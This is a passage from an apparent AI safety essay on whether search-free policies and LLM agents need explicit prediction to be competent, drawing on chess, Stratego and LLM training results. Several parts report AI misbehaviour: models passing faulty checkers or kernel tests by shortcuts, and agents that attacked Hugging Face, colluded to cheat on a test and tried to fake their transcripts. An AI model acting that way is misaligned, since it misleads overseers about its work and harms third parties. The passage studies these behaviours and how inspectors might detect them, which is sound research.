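The table describes each policy playing without added search. Nobody has run the stalemate test on them, so the entries under (b) are based on how the systems work. All six would fail the test. AlphaZero with its search switched on would pass wherever the search reached the stalemate.

Two entries need explaining. A Dreamer policy can't respond immediately when the value of an outcome changes, but if Dreamer's model had the new reward, the policy could learn to pursue it from imagined sequences, without more practice in the real task. The Stratego network's entry under (c) depends on whether a finished practice game counts as computing the outcome of a move, and the comparison with natural selection suggests that it doesn't.

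| System | (a) Represents outcomes when choosing | (b) Adapts at once to an outcome's new worth | (c) Outcomes computed in its history | (d) Selected by outcomes that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame tablebase | Only as stored results | No, someone must rebuild it | Yes, for every position | No |
| Engine copy (DeepMind's transformer) | As one value per move; inner look-ahead untested | No | Yes, by Stockfish's search | No, it learned from the engine's values |
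| Tree-search student (Leela's network alone) | Later moves too, in hard puzzles | No | Yes, by its teacher's search | Partly, through game results |
| Self-play policy (Stratego move network) | As a value for the position; inner look-ahead untested | No | Disputed, probably not | Yes |
| Dreamer policy | No imagined futures; inner look-ahead untested | No, but it could retrain in imagination | Yes, in a learned model | Only indirectly, through the data that trained its model |
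| Evolved reflex (an infant's fear of a drop) | Not needed | No, the infant hangs back even over solid glass | No | Yes |

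## Where language-model agents could get their foresight

Board games give a learning program exact rules for what each move leads to, replays that take very little compute, and a clear result. An LLM agent, which is a language model that repeatedly issues commands to a computer and reads the output, has much less to learn from. Its work may involve web pages, unfamiliar code or other people. If the rejoinder holds for these agents too, something in their training must have supplied the foresight that Stockfish and tree search gave the chess networks. The candidates are text by people who planned ahead, practice on tasks whose results a program can check, and the model's own written reasoning.

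### Text by people who planned

Developers first train an LLM to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Many of the people who wrote that text had worked out the consequences of their actions. For example, thousands of guides to upgrading a database might put the backup before the upgrade because their writers knew that a failed upgrade can destroy data. A model trained on those guides will tend to run the commands in the same order, much as chess networks trained on human games pick up sound moves.

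A game record contains only moves, but text often gives the reasons as well. Some guides explain why the backup comes first, and some forum posts describe what happened to people who skipped it. To predict such a post accurately, the model has to predict the reported result of an action from descriptions of the situation and the action. That is close to LeCun's definition of a world model, except that the states are descriptions and the results are the ones people thought worth writing about. Each of Stockfish's labels was a single number, with no description of what would follow. Training on text may therefore teach a model to predict consequences, in addition to giving it the conclusions of people who predicted them. However, the model may not use those predictions when it chooses a command.

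Imitation has limits, though. The model may learn the order of the commands from the guides without learning the reason for it, which becomes a problem when that reason no longer applies, for example when the disk is too full to hold a backup. It also can't copy a method that nobody has written down. If it makes a mistake, it may end up in a situation that its examples don't cover, because the people it copied didn't make that mistake. *Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) gives a weakness of this sort as a reason for not relying on copying alone.

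In other cases the right result is easy to recognise but hard to demonstrate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training LLMs, argues that a developer who can check the result of an attempt doesn't need to show the model how to get there. For example, a patch to a program can be tested regardless of how the model produced it.

### Practice with a checker

This kind of training resembles self-play in Stratego, with a checking program in place of the game's result.

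1. The developer gives the model a task, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a faulty program with a set of tests.
2. The model writes several attempts. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A program checks the end result of each attempt and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.
4. The learning rule makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely.

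*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as

−E[verify(y, y\*)] + β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is the model's attempt, y\* is the reference answer, and verify is the checker's score. The second term measures how far the model π has drifted from a reference version of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty, which is similar to the one that kept DeepNash's self-play from cycling. The guide lists wins and losses in games among the outcomes that a program can check, next to maths, code and formal proofs.

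Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem, and two succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0. One popular learning rule, group relative policy optimization, subtracts the group's average score, 0.25, from each attempt's score. Each success gets a credit of 0.75 and each failure −0.25, and the rule then rescales these credits by the spread of the scores. The credit applies to every token in the attempt, including any mistakes that the model later corrected.

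As in self-play, the outcomes that shape the model actually occurred, because the tests run on code the model wrote. This candidate therefore gives the rejoinder little support.

If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0, so every attempt gets zero credit and the model learns nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the main difficulty of this training as exploring a huge number of possible responses when successes may be rare. Self-play avoids the problem because a beginner plays another beginner and wins about half of the decisive games. An LLM must already solve a task occasionally before it can improve by practising it, and it gets that initial ability largely from text. This makes it hard to separate the skill it gained from text from the skill it gained through practice.

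Developers also have to build a starting state and a test of success for each task, which a game already has. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes how to do this for agents that operate ordinary software through its graphical interface. Each task has a fixed starting state E₀, a reference finishing state E\*, and a checking program R that must return 0 for E₀ and 1 for E\*. Writing these by hand takes a lot of work because the instruction, the starting state and the check all have to agree, so UI-Mate automates the process.

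A check can meet both conditions and still accept a wrong result. Suppose the instruction is to rename draft.txt to final.txt, and the check looks only for a file called final.txt. It returns 0 at the start and 1 after a correct renaming, but it also returns 1 if the agent creates an empty final.txt and leaves draft.txt alone. A second stage of UI-Mate's procedure tests the checks for such faults and repairs them.

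Models do exploit such faults. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that had to write custom kernels (small programs for graphics processors). Some passed the tests by calling ready-made components instead. As with the cars that drove around a simulated red light, training gave the models the designers' foresight, including its gaps.

### How far practice carries over

Most tasks people want an agent to do have no such checker, so it matters whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to them. In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion weights. Each copy got 5,000 prompts, and only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward differed. In one version, the model practised maths problems and a rule checked its answers. In another, it replied to everyday requests and was scored by a reward model, a network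 trained on people's preferences between replies. They also trained a copy to imitate 5,000 worked maths solutions.

| Score (%) | Maths problems | Competition maths (AIME) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Imitating maths solutions | 65.8 | 14.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 |
| Maths practice, rule checks answers | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
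| Everyday requests, reward model scores replies | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The conversation score is the share of comparisons the model wins, as judged by another LLM and corrected for length. Training on maths raised the code score by 24 points, although the maths prompts contained almost no programming. It also raised the conversation score, but to less than half the score reached by training with the reward model. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, scored 30.3 on conversation, which didn't close the gap.

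Imitation did well on the competition problems but worst on the ordinary maths problems, where it lowered the score. This is a poor test of imitation in general, because the model was small, copied 5,000 examples and had already learned from a great deal of text.

The reward model supports the rejoinder better than the checker does. It estimates how a person would judge a reply that no person will read, so it predicts a consequence, and training builds that prediction into the LLM. The LLM trained this way did about as well at maths and code as the one trained on maths. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correct reasoning.

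*RLPR* (2025) proposes a different way to train without a checker. The model reasons about a question, and its reward is the probability it then assigns to a reference answer. This extends training to fields where a correct answer can be worded in many ways, but someone still has to write the reference, so the model partly learns to agree with that person.

Yin and colleagues used only tests that require a single reply. The sceptics' claim is about long series of actions whose results nobody can check, and these tests don't show whether practice on checkable tasks prepares an agent for them.

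### Copying the model's own reasoning

The long reasoning that many LLMs write out before they answer is a close equivalent of the tree search that AlphaZero learns from. Each token takes another run of the same network. Developers can train the model to give the answer without writing out the reasoning.

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) call this internalization in *Learning through Internalization*. By their definition, a network has internalized a procedure if new weights let it give the same output as the original procedure on every input, in less time. They name AlphaGo Zero as an earlier example. No real system is likely to meet this condition for every input, so experiments measure how close it comes.

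Kalwar and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without long reasoning. One task was graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. They had the model solve training problems with its reasoning switched on and kept the problems it got right. They then trained copies of the model in two ways, both with reasoning switched off.

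The simpler way was to train a copy to reproduce the solutions, leaving out some or all of the reasoning that had led to them. In the other, the student sees only the problem and writes its own response. A teacher, which is a fixed copy of the original model, also sees some or all of the reasoning. At each token, the loss is

Σ q(w) log (q(w) / p(w)),

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens w, q is the student's probability and p is the teacher's. If the student is evenly split between "red" and "blue" and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.51. It falls to 0 when the two agree, so the student learns to write as if it had already done the reasoning that only the teacher can see.

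| Qwen3-4B on graph colouring | Average length on familiar graphs | Familiar graphs solved | Harder graphs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning (the teacher) | about 6,000 tokens | 92% | 45% |
| Trained on solutions alone | 68 tokens | 88.7% | 11.4% |
| Trained to match the teacher, all reasoning hidden | 68 tokens | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Trained to match the teacher, first 70% hidden | 3,274 tokens | 97.5% | 79.5% |

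The familiar graphs need three or four colours, like those in training, and the harder ones need six. Before training, the model with its reasoning switched off solved 29% of the familiar graphs. After training on solutions alone, the student solved almost as many of them as the teacher, with answers about a ninetieth as long. But on the harder graphs it solved only about a quarter as many as the teacher. On school maths problems, which were unrelated to its training, it solved none and kept writing until it ran out of tokens.

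So the student learned to match most of the teacher's results on one kind of problem, but it picked up little of whatever let the teacher handle another. Kalwar and colleagues conclude from the third row that moving the whole reasoning process into the weights isn't feasible for graph colouring. Their second row complicates this, because a different training method did it for familiar graphs. The student in the last row did far better than the teacher on the harder graphs, but it was still reasoning, since it wrote thousands of tokens.

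On the school maths problems, the teacher scored 94% using about 2,300 tokens, and the same model with reasoning switched off scored 86% using about 260. A student trained on maths to match the teacher, with all the reasoning hidden, scored 92%. Training closed most of the gap between the two modes, but the student still did some of its reasoning in its written answers. These averaged about 290 tokens, enough to set out the steps of a school problem.

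This was also a single round with a fixed teacher, so it is closer to copying an engine once than to the full AlphaZero loop.

Tsilivis and colleagues found a similar weakness in a simpler task. The model gets a counter's starting value and a list of additions, and must work out the final value. The counter goes back to 0 each time it reaches a limit, so with a limit of 5, a start of 2 and additions of 4, 3 and 1, it goes to 1, 4 and 0. The researchers first trained small transformers to write every intermediate value, then removed those values from the training examples a few at a time. The more of these values the models learned to skip, the less accurate they were on lists sampled differently from the training lists. The researchers attribute this to shortcuts that a network can use instead of calculating step by step.

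Another result in the same paper supports the rejoinder. A parity task asks whether the number of 1s at certain hidden positions in a string is odd or even. Learning this from strings and answers alone is computationally hard. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer can learn it from written steps and then keep the skill as the steps are removed from training. Someone who saw only the finished network would see it answer in one run, but it could hardly have learned to do this without the written steps.

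It is less certain that a model's foresight lies in its written reasoning. Kalwar and colleagues cite evidence that a correct answer doesn't depend on correct reasoning before it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes written steps as a kind of external memory, but also reports that models can work out steps internally when researchers replace them with placeholders. Writing the steps may help partly because it gives the network more runs in which to compute. If so, some of what distillation moves into the weights is extra computation with no particular connection to predicting consequences.

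Reasoning can also end up outside the network. *Program Distillation* (2026) describes turning an LLM's reasoning into a program that then runs without the model. This is almost as pure a case of displaced foresight as the stored control law, since the model reasons once and the program acts on the result later. A person can read the program and see which cases it covers, which is much harder with a network's weights.

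### Answers without written reasoning

Researchers can also test what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models questions that require recalling several facts in sequence and made them answer immediately. One question was which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions right and 34% of the three-step ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and did better than the later Opus 4.5.

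Recalling facts in two steps has the same structure as looking two moves ahead, because the result of the first step is the starting point for the second, although recalling facts isn't predicting consequences. These scores suggest that the models could do a little of this step-by-step reasoning without writing it out, and that their ability dropped quickly with each added step. Newer models may do better.

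How much a model works out without writing it down also depends on the problem. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short and demanded an answer. Often the answer didn't change, especially with larger models. On easy problems, researchers can read a model's answer from its activations well before it finishes writing, so the written reasoning seems to be partly a report of a decision already made. On graph colouring, however, Qwen3-4B did far worse without written reasoning.

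### Agents that reason before they act

The strongest agents of 2026 write out their reasoning before they issue commands, and often include what they expect a command to do. Such an agent therefore looks ahead when it decides, in addition to any foresight it got from training. It can do this without a search program by writing down an option, describing the likely result and rejecting the option. It can also run a harmless command to see what happens, which is trial rather than prediction.

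Because such agents predict consequences, their successes don't show that an agent can be competent without prediction, or that foresight from training is enough for an agent to act without looking ahead. The theorem on general agents doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't establish whether an agent uses its model of the environment when it chooses.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are an example. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' unedited reasoning. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks. They joined mainly because they expected it to help a shared effort to cheat on the test they were taking, and because they tended to help their peers. METR relied heavily on AI tools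 to read the transcripts, and it warns that these tools were often unreliable.

Incidents of this kind therefore can't test whether an agent can be competent without predicting consequences. They fit the sceptics' view that dangerous pursuit of a goal involves foreseeing consequences, but they count against the view that LLMs can't foresee them. The agents' forecasts weren't always right. Many believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting an answer the wrong way, and they spent days looking for ways to fake the record. According to METR, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

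## Whether the argument defeats the evidence from search-free play

The statement that competence needs no explicit prediction can mean three different things.

- Claim A: a system can act competently although no program works out future states when it acts.
- Claim B: a system can become competent although nothing in its making predicted consequences, neither the training program nor a teacher.
- Claim C: a system can act competently although its network doesn't work out future states internally either.

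The rejoinder contradicts only claim B. It depends on claim A, because foresight can't have moved from play to training if players still need it during play. It has no bearing on claim C, because a network's training history doesn't establish what the network computes now.

### The claims and the training methods

Each of the three claims is about what is possible, so one competent system without the ingredient in question is enough to establish it. The table shows whether each training method has produced such a system.

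| Origin of the policy | A: no search when it acts | B: no prediction in its making | C: no look-ahead inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of best endgame moves, stored control law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copy of a chess engine | Yes | No | Untested |
| Copy of human players | Yes | Only if the players' own foresight doesn't count | Untested |
| Student of a tree search | Yes | No | No for Leela, at least in hard puzzles |
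| Practice without search or a learned model | Yes | Probably | No for the Sokoban player, untested for the Stratego network |
| Practice in a learned model (Dreamer) | Yes | No | Untested |

Claim A holds for every method. Search clearly helps in chess, but the Stratego network outplayed three of the world's four best players without it.

Claim C is certain only for tables and stored control laws, because anyone can read the whole mechanism. A stored control law contains no representation of later states and still matches the optimiser it replaces, so a system can act well with no prediction either around it or inside it. But these systems cover very small domains, and a program worked out all their answers in advance, so they do not support claim B.

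The rejoinder is true of every row marked "No" under claim B. It is also true of networks that copy human players, if the players' own thinking counts as part of how the network was made.

The argument fails against the Stratego network, unless playing a practice game to the end counts as predicting it. Claim B is only that competence can arise without prediction, so this one network is enough to establish it, no matter how many chess networks the argument applies to. Nobody has yet found a strong player of a large game that supports claims B and C together. The Stratego network may have developed look-ahead through practice, as the Sokoban player did, and researchers could check this by examining the network as they examined Leela.

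### Which claim the sceptics have to deny

Sceptics want to infer that a particular system can't pursue a dangerous goal because it lacks a predictive model. Since that system is already trained and running, their inference needs the premise that no system can steer events well unless it predicts consequences as it acts, either in a surrounding program or inside its network. Whether something predicted consequences during training doesn't matter to that premise.

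The sceptics' own statements mostly fit this reading. According to *Sutton's View* (2025), a commentary on Richard Sutton's criticism of LLMs, LLMs lack a world model that would let them predict outcomes before acting. However, the loose use of "world model" makes this claim easy to confuse with one about training. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term to learned simulators as well as to predictive models of how states change. The term can therefore cover both a simulator that a developer discards after training and a model that an agent consults before every action.

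LeCun's own plans for an agent allow for claim A. In slides for a colloquium, LeCun (2022) described an agent with two ways of acting. In Mode 1, a policy module picks an action directly from the current state. In Mode 2, which resembles model predictive control, a world model predicts the outcome of each proposed sequence of actions.

LeCun's agent "compiles" Mode 2 into Mode 1 by training the policy module on the actions that Mode 2 found. The training rule, given in course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), adjusts the policy's weights to reduce the divergence D(ǎ[t], A(s[t])) between the planned action ǎ[t] and the policy's choice A(s[t]) at time t. The same kind of training produces a copy of a chess engine.

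The best-known sceptic's design therefore includes displaced foresight. An agent built this way could act competently in Mode 1 without predicting anything at that moment. Unlike a search-free chess network, it would keep its world model and could return to Mode 2 when it met something unfamiliar.

Suppose a locksmith works out how to open one model of safe and writes down the steps. A burglar who knows nothing about locks follows them and empties the safe. The burglar depended on the locksmith's foresight, but the bank still lost its money. If the bank had judged the burglar harmless because he couldn't explain how a lock works, it would have been wrong, and learning about the locksmith afterwards wouldn't make the judgement right. The same reply applies to the rejoinder, because a system's danger depends on what it can do, wherever it got the ability.

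The best answer to this reply is that the origin of a skill shows how far the skill extends. If the bank buys a different model of safe, the burglar is stuck, while the locksmith only needs more time. A sceptic can say that real danger comes from systems that keep getting past new obstacles, and that a system relying on an earlier process's foresight will fail where that foresight ended. This is a reasonable position, but it replaces the claim that a system without prediction can't be dangerous with the claim that it can be dangerous only in situations some earlier process has prepared it for. How wide that range of situations is will be a factual question about each system.

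Sceptics could instead deny claim C and say that strong players do predict, inside their networks. The experiments on Leela and the Sokoban player give this some support. This reply would save the principle that competence requires prediction, but the principle would lose its main use, because if networks can develop look-ahead that nobody programmed, nobody can conclude from a system's design that it has none.

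The theorem by Richens and colleagues, which sceptics might welcome as proof that general agents need world models, leads to the same difficulty. Richens and colleagues set it against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from acting and perceiving without internal representation. The theorem applies to any agent that succeeds at many long goals, so sceptics could use it to show that a particular agent lacks a model only by first showing that the agent fails at such goals. The argument from missing models would then add nothing.

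### The premise that would rescue the sceptics

The sceptics' inference would work again if they added the premise that, outside games, either nothing can give a system foresight during training or the foresight it gains covers too few situations to help in new ones. The full argument would then run as follows.

1. A system acts competently only if it predicts consequences when it acts, or if its training supplied the results of prediction or of a great deal of practice.
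2. Outside games, no training supplies enough of either.
3. This system doesn't predict consequences when it acts.
4. So it isn't competent outside games, and can't pursue a dangerous goal there.

Step 1 has to include practice, because otherwise the Stratego network would be a counterexample. This makes step 2 harder to defend, since it then has to rule out practice as well as teachers.

There is a reason to restrict the argument to the world outside games. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how would a language model become goal directed*, one participant reports the view that chess engines already pursue goals by explicit forecasts, but in a domain that contains only legal moves. On this view, the dangerous systems are those that work over broad domains, where anything in the world is a possible means to their ends. We could therefore learn little about danger from board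 games, whichever side the evidence favoured.

Steven Byrnes (2026) gives the fullest argument for the premise in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, though he doesn't share the sceptics' conclusion. He asks how an AI could run innovative companies for years or invent new scientific paradigms. Random actions would practically never achieve such things, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI wants certain outcomes and runs something like a search for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism, or it imitates people. He believes that LLMs owe almost all their abilities to imitation, and that imitation can't take them far beyond what people have already written.

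Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of LLMs in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then looks for new science and technology. Humans passed a similar test by developing writing and industry without being given training data for them. Byrnes thinks LLMs as we know them would fail. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he argues that it would have to depend on the ideas' results, or errors would pile up.

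Commenters on the post objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of LLM training. They also argued that people invent things, so a faithful imitation of people should too. Byrnes replied that an LLM can imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory, but can't imitate the learning itself in a way that would carry over to a subject missing from its training data.

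The chess results fit his distinction fairly well, since DeepMind's transformer was weaker than the engine it copied, while AlphaZero's repeated searches kept improving its network. Copying a strong player reproduces one stage of its development, and improving further takes more search or practice.

But Byrnes's argument helps the sceptics less than it appears to. He counts reinforcement learning as consequentialism, so his division puts the Stratego network on the consequentialist side even though its training involved no prediction. He contrasts imitation with selection by results, so his argument doesn't show that prediction is necessary. He also expects developers to keep working until they have built systems that can go far beyond human data, and expects those systems to be ruthless by default.

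The claim that no source of foresight exists outside games is hard to defend for LLMs, since they learn from text by people who planned ahead. The premise is especially weak for computer intrusion, because an attacker can easily repeat attempts against a copy of the target, and a program can check whether an attempt worked. Only the premise's claim about thin coverage remains plausible.

### Chess from unfamiliar starting positions

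Two groups have tested how well search-free chess networks play in positions that their training covered thinly. In Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, the back-rank pieces start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are useless, but the rules and aim stay almost the same. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network, with 9 million weights, had a blitz rating against bots of 2054 in standard chess but only 1539 in Chess960. They concluded that the change was too great for their networks to handle.

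In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Anna Mészáros, Patrik Reizinger and Ferenc Huszár trained a network with 270 million weights to output Stockfish's best move. They first removed the 0.43% of positions in the data that can arise only after a pawn has promoted, such as those with three white queens. They tested the network on positions of the kind they had removed, and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of an engine.

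They also had the network play Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The engine column in the table below gives the network's lead over the second-weakest engine in each tournament.

| Game | Legal moves | Elo lead over the engine | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.9% | +214 | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | −24 | 1571 |
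| Horde | 96.0% | −289 | 1178 |

With the pieces shuffled, as in Chess960, the network lost about 240 rating points against engines, which search afresh from any position, but almost none against opponents on Lichess. Lichess rates standard chess and Chess960 in separate pools, so the two ratings are not directly comparable, but the network's standing among players also fell only a little, from better than 48.5% of them in standard chess to better than 42.9% in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the pieces handicaps them as well.

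This result partly supports the rescuing premise, because the network's skill did depend on coverage. But a system is dangerous if it does better than the people trying to stop it, and their habits also come from familiar cases. Thin coverage therefore protects them only if it hurts the system more. The Lichess games were bullet games, which leave players little time to think. People with time to work out what to do would be closer to the engines.

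In Horde, the network did much worse against both kinds of opponent. It still won 76 of its 250 games as Black against engines designed for the variant, although it had never seen a board without a white king. Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess, and in Horde it is Black's whole aim. A habit can serve a goal it didn't develop for, so it is risky to assume that a system is useless as soon as conditions change.

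Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, which is a theoretical reason to think that changed conditions are harder to handle. Suppose a barometer's needle falls whenever a storm approaches. An agent that knows how likely each combination of needle and weather is to follow each action can reach any goal in this world, even if it doesn't know that the weather moves the needle and not the reverse. If someone jams the needle, the agent needs to know which causes which. Richens and colleagues also point out that if learning how a domain works is infeasible, no agent is guaranteed to succeed at long tasks there unless it learns on the job, which it can do only as fast as the world responds. This supports the sceptics about open-ended domains, but it limits agents that plan as much as agents that don't.

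### Millidge's case for amortised systems

Beren Millidge turned the dependence on coverage into an argument about safety in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), which he wrote at the AI company Conjecture. He distinguishes two ways of solving a problem. In simplified notation, a direct optimiser that meets a situation s computes

a\* = argmax U(s, a),

where U(s, a) is how good action a is in that situation. Tree search is his classic example. An amortised optimiser starts from a set of situations with known solutions a\*. Training chooses the weights φ that make the average loss L(a\*, f(s; φ)) as small as possible, and the system then answers any new situation with f(s; φ).

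A developer with a reward model for an LLM's replies can have the LLM write a hundred replies to each request and keep the one that scores highest, or she can train the LLM until its first reply tends to score well.

Millidge counts model-free reinforcement learning as amortised, because it uses rewards only to update a policy. So every search-free player in this debate is an amortised optimiser in his sense. He gives a four-part argument that such systems are safer.

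1. With enough computation, a direct optimiser can behave in ways that have nothing to do with its past behaviour. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and computing power to play arbitrarily well.
2. An amortised system can do only what its network generalises to from the training data, and current networks almost certainly can't generalise accurately to situations arbitrarily far from those data.
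3. Extra computation therefore brings the network closer to the pattern in its data. If that pattern gives little probability to dangerous behaviour, more computation makes the system safer, and the main risk is that it generalises wrongly.
4. Such systems probably improve slowly and predictably as developers add computation and data, so sudden jumps in ability are less likely.

He gives the example of asking a future language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. No such book is in the training data. A better model would only come closer to what people today would write if they tried to imagine one.

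This argument is better than the sceptics' because it doesn't depend on prediction being necessary for competence. Millidge can accept that a search-free system plays superbly and still expect its skill to be limited to situations similar to its training data. He wrote that he was highly uncertain about this view, and he expected advanced AI to be a hybrid that relies mostly on amortised skills.

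His condition about the data is demanding, though, and readers of the post questioned whether training data stay fixed. In reinforcement learning, developers mostly use extra computation to generate more experience, so the data change as the system improves. If dangerous solutions appear in that experience, an amortised system will learn them like any others. Removing them from the data could then be as hard as keeping a direct optimiser away from them.

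The history of game programs supports this objection. AlphaZero's network stays close to its training data, but search produced those data, and by the end they were far better than any human play. For such a network, staying close to the data means staying close to whatever the search discovered. The truer the rejoinder is, the less reassuring Millidge's argument becomes, because a system that looks merely imitative still learns the discoveries that foresight put into its data.

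Another objection is that an amortised system may contain a direct optimiser. Millidge raised this possibility himself but thought direct optimisation would be quite challenging for current networks, which run a fixed number of steps and can't easily branch as a tree search does. Some readers thought he was too confident about what searching requires. Others replied that a network could have learned enough rules of thumb to look as if it pursued a goal, without doing any search.

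Later experiments partly support both sides. Leela's network has the fixed-length design that Millidge described and still represents later moves in hard puzzles, but nobody has shown that it searches as widely as a tree search. The network that learned to plan in Sokoban had the repeated computation that he thought such planning would need.

Anyone with a policy network can also add search from outside by writing a program that uses the network to suggest actions and then works out where they lead. Readers mentioned AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model to set itself tasks and carry them out. Millidge had already described written reasoning as a basic form of direct optimisation. We can infer little from a guarantee about the policy alone about how the policy will behave when combined with search, and in chess the combination can be far stronger.

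One reader doubted a smaller claim in the argument, that behaviour far from the data should be predictable from results near them. Mészáros and colleagues' tests support this doubt. Their network matched Stockfish's first choice in 70.5% of ordinary puzzles and in 67.7% of puzzles with kinds of position missing from its training. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it matched in only 2.0%, although 90% of its moves were still legal. Nobody could have predicted both results from the score on ordinary puzzles. Millidge's argument is probably right that such a system gets weaker far from its data, but it doesn't establish where the weakness begins.

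### What it changes in practice

The disagreement affects where a safety inspector should look. If danger required prediction at the moment of action, an inspector could concentrate on systems with a planner or a world model, read the plans they consider, and limit how long they compute before each action. A search-free policy gives the inspector much less to examine, because it produces an action in one run of a network and leaves no list of rejected options. Researchers can look for hidden look-ahead in the network's activations, but this has required careful work on one network at a time.

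The inspector would do better to examine what shaped such a policy. In the driving simulator, the fault that led cars to use the oncoming lane at red lights was easy to describe once someone looked at how the simulator represented a red light, but it would have been much harder to find in the weights. The equivalent fault for an engine copy is the engine's misjudgements, and for an LLM that practised on checked tasks, it is whatever the checks wrongly accept. Millidge similarly concludes that for amortised systems, dataset design matters as well as reward design.

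For systems whose internals nobody can inspect, Richens and colleagues suggest recovering a model from an agent's choices and using it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. So far, they have recovered such models only in a small artificial environment.

A defender who faces a search-free policy can change the situation and may gain time until someone retrains the policy. The same change would do little against a planner whose model is still correct, although the new-maze experiments suggest that a planner with a learned model may benefit little from searching. Shuffling the back rank hurt the chess network against engines but hardly at all against people, so a defender who counts on a small change to defeat the policy's habits may gain nothing.

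If an inspector tests a policy without search before release, the result is a lower limit on what the policy can do with search. Search helped Leela much more than it helped the Stratego network, so an inspector has to measure the gain from search separately for each new system.
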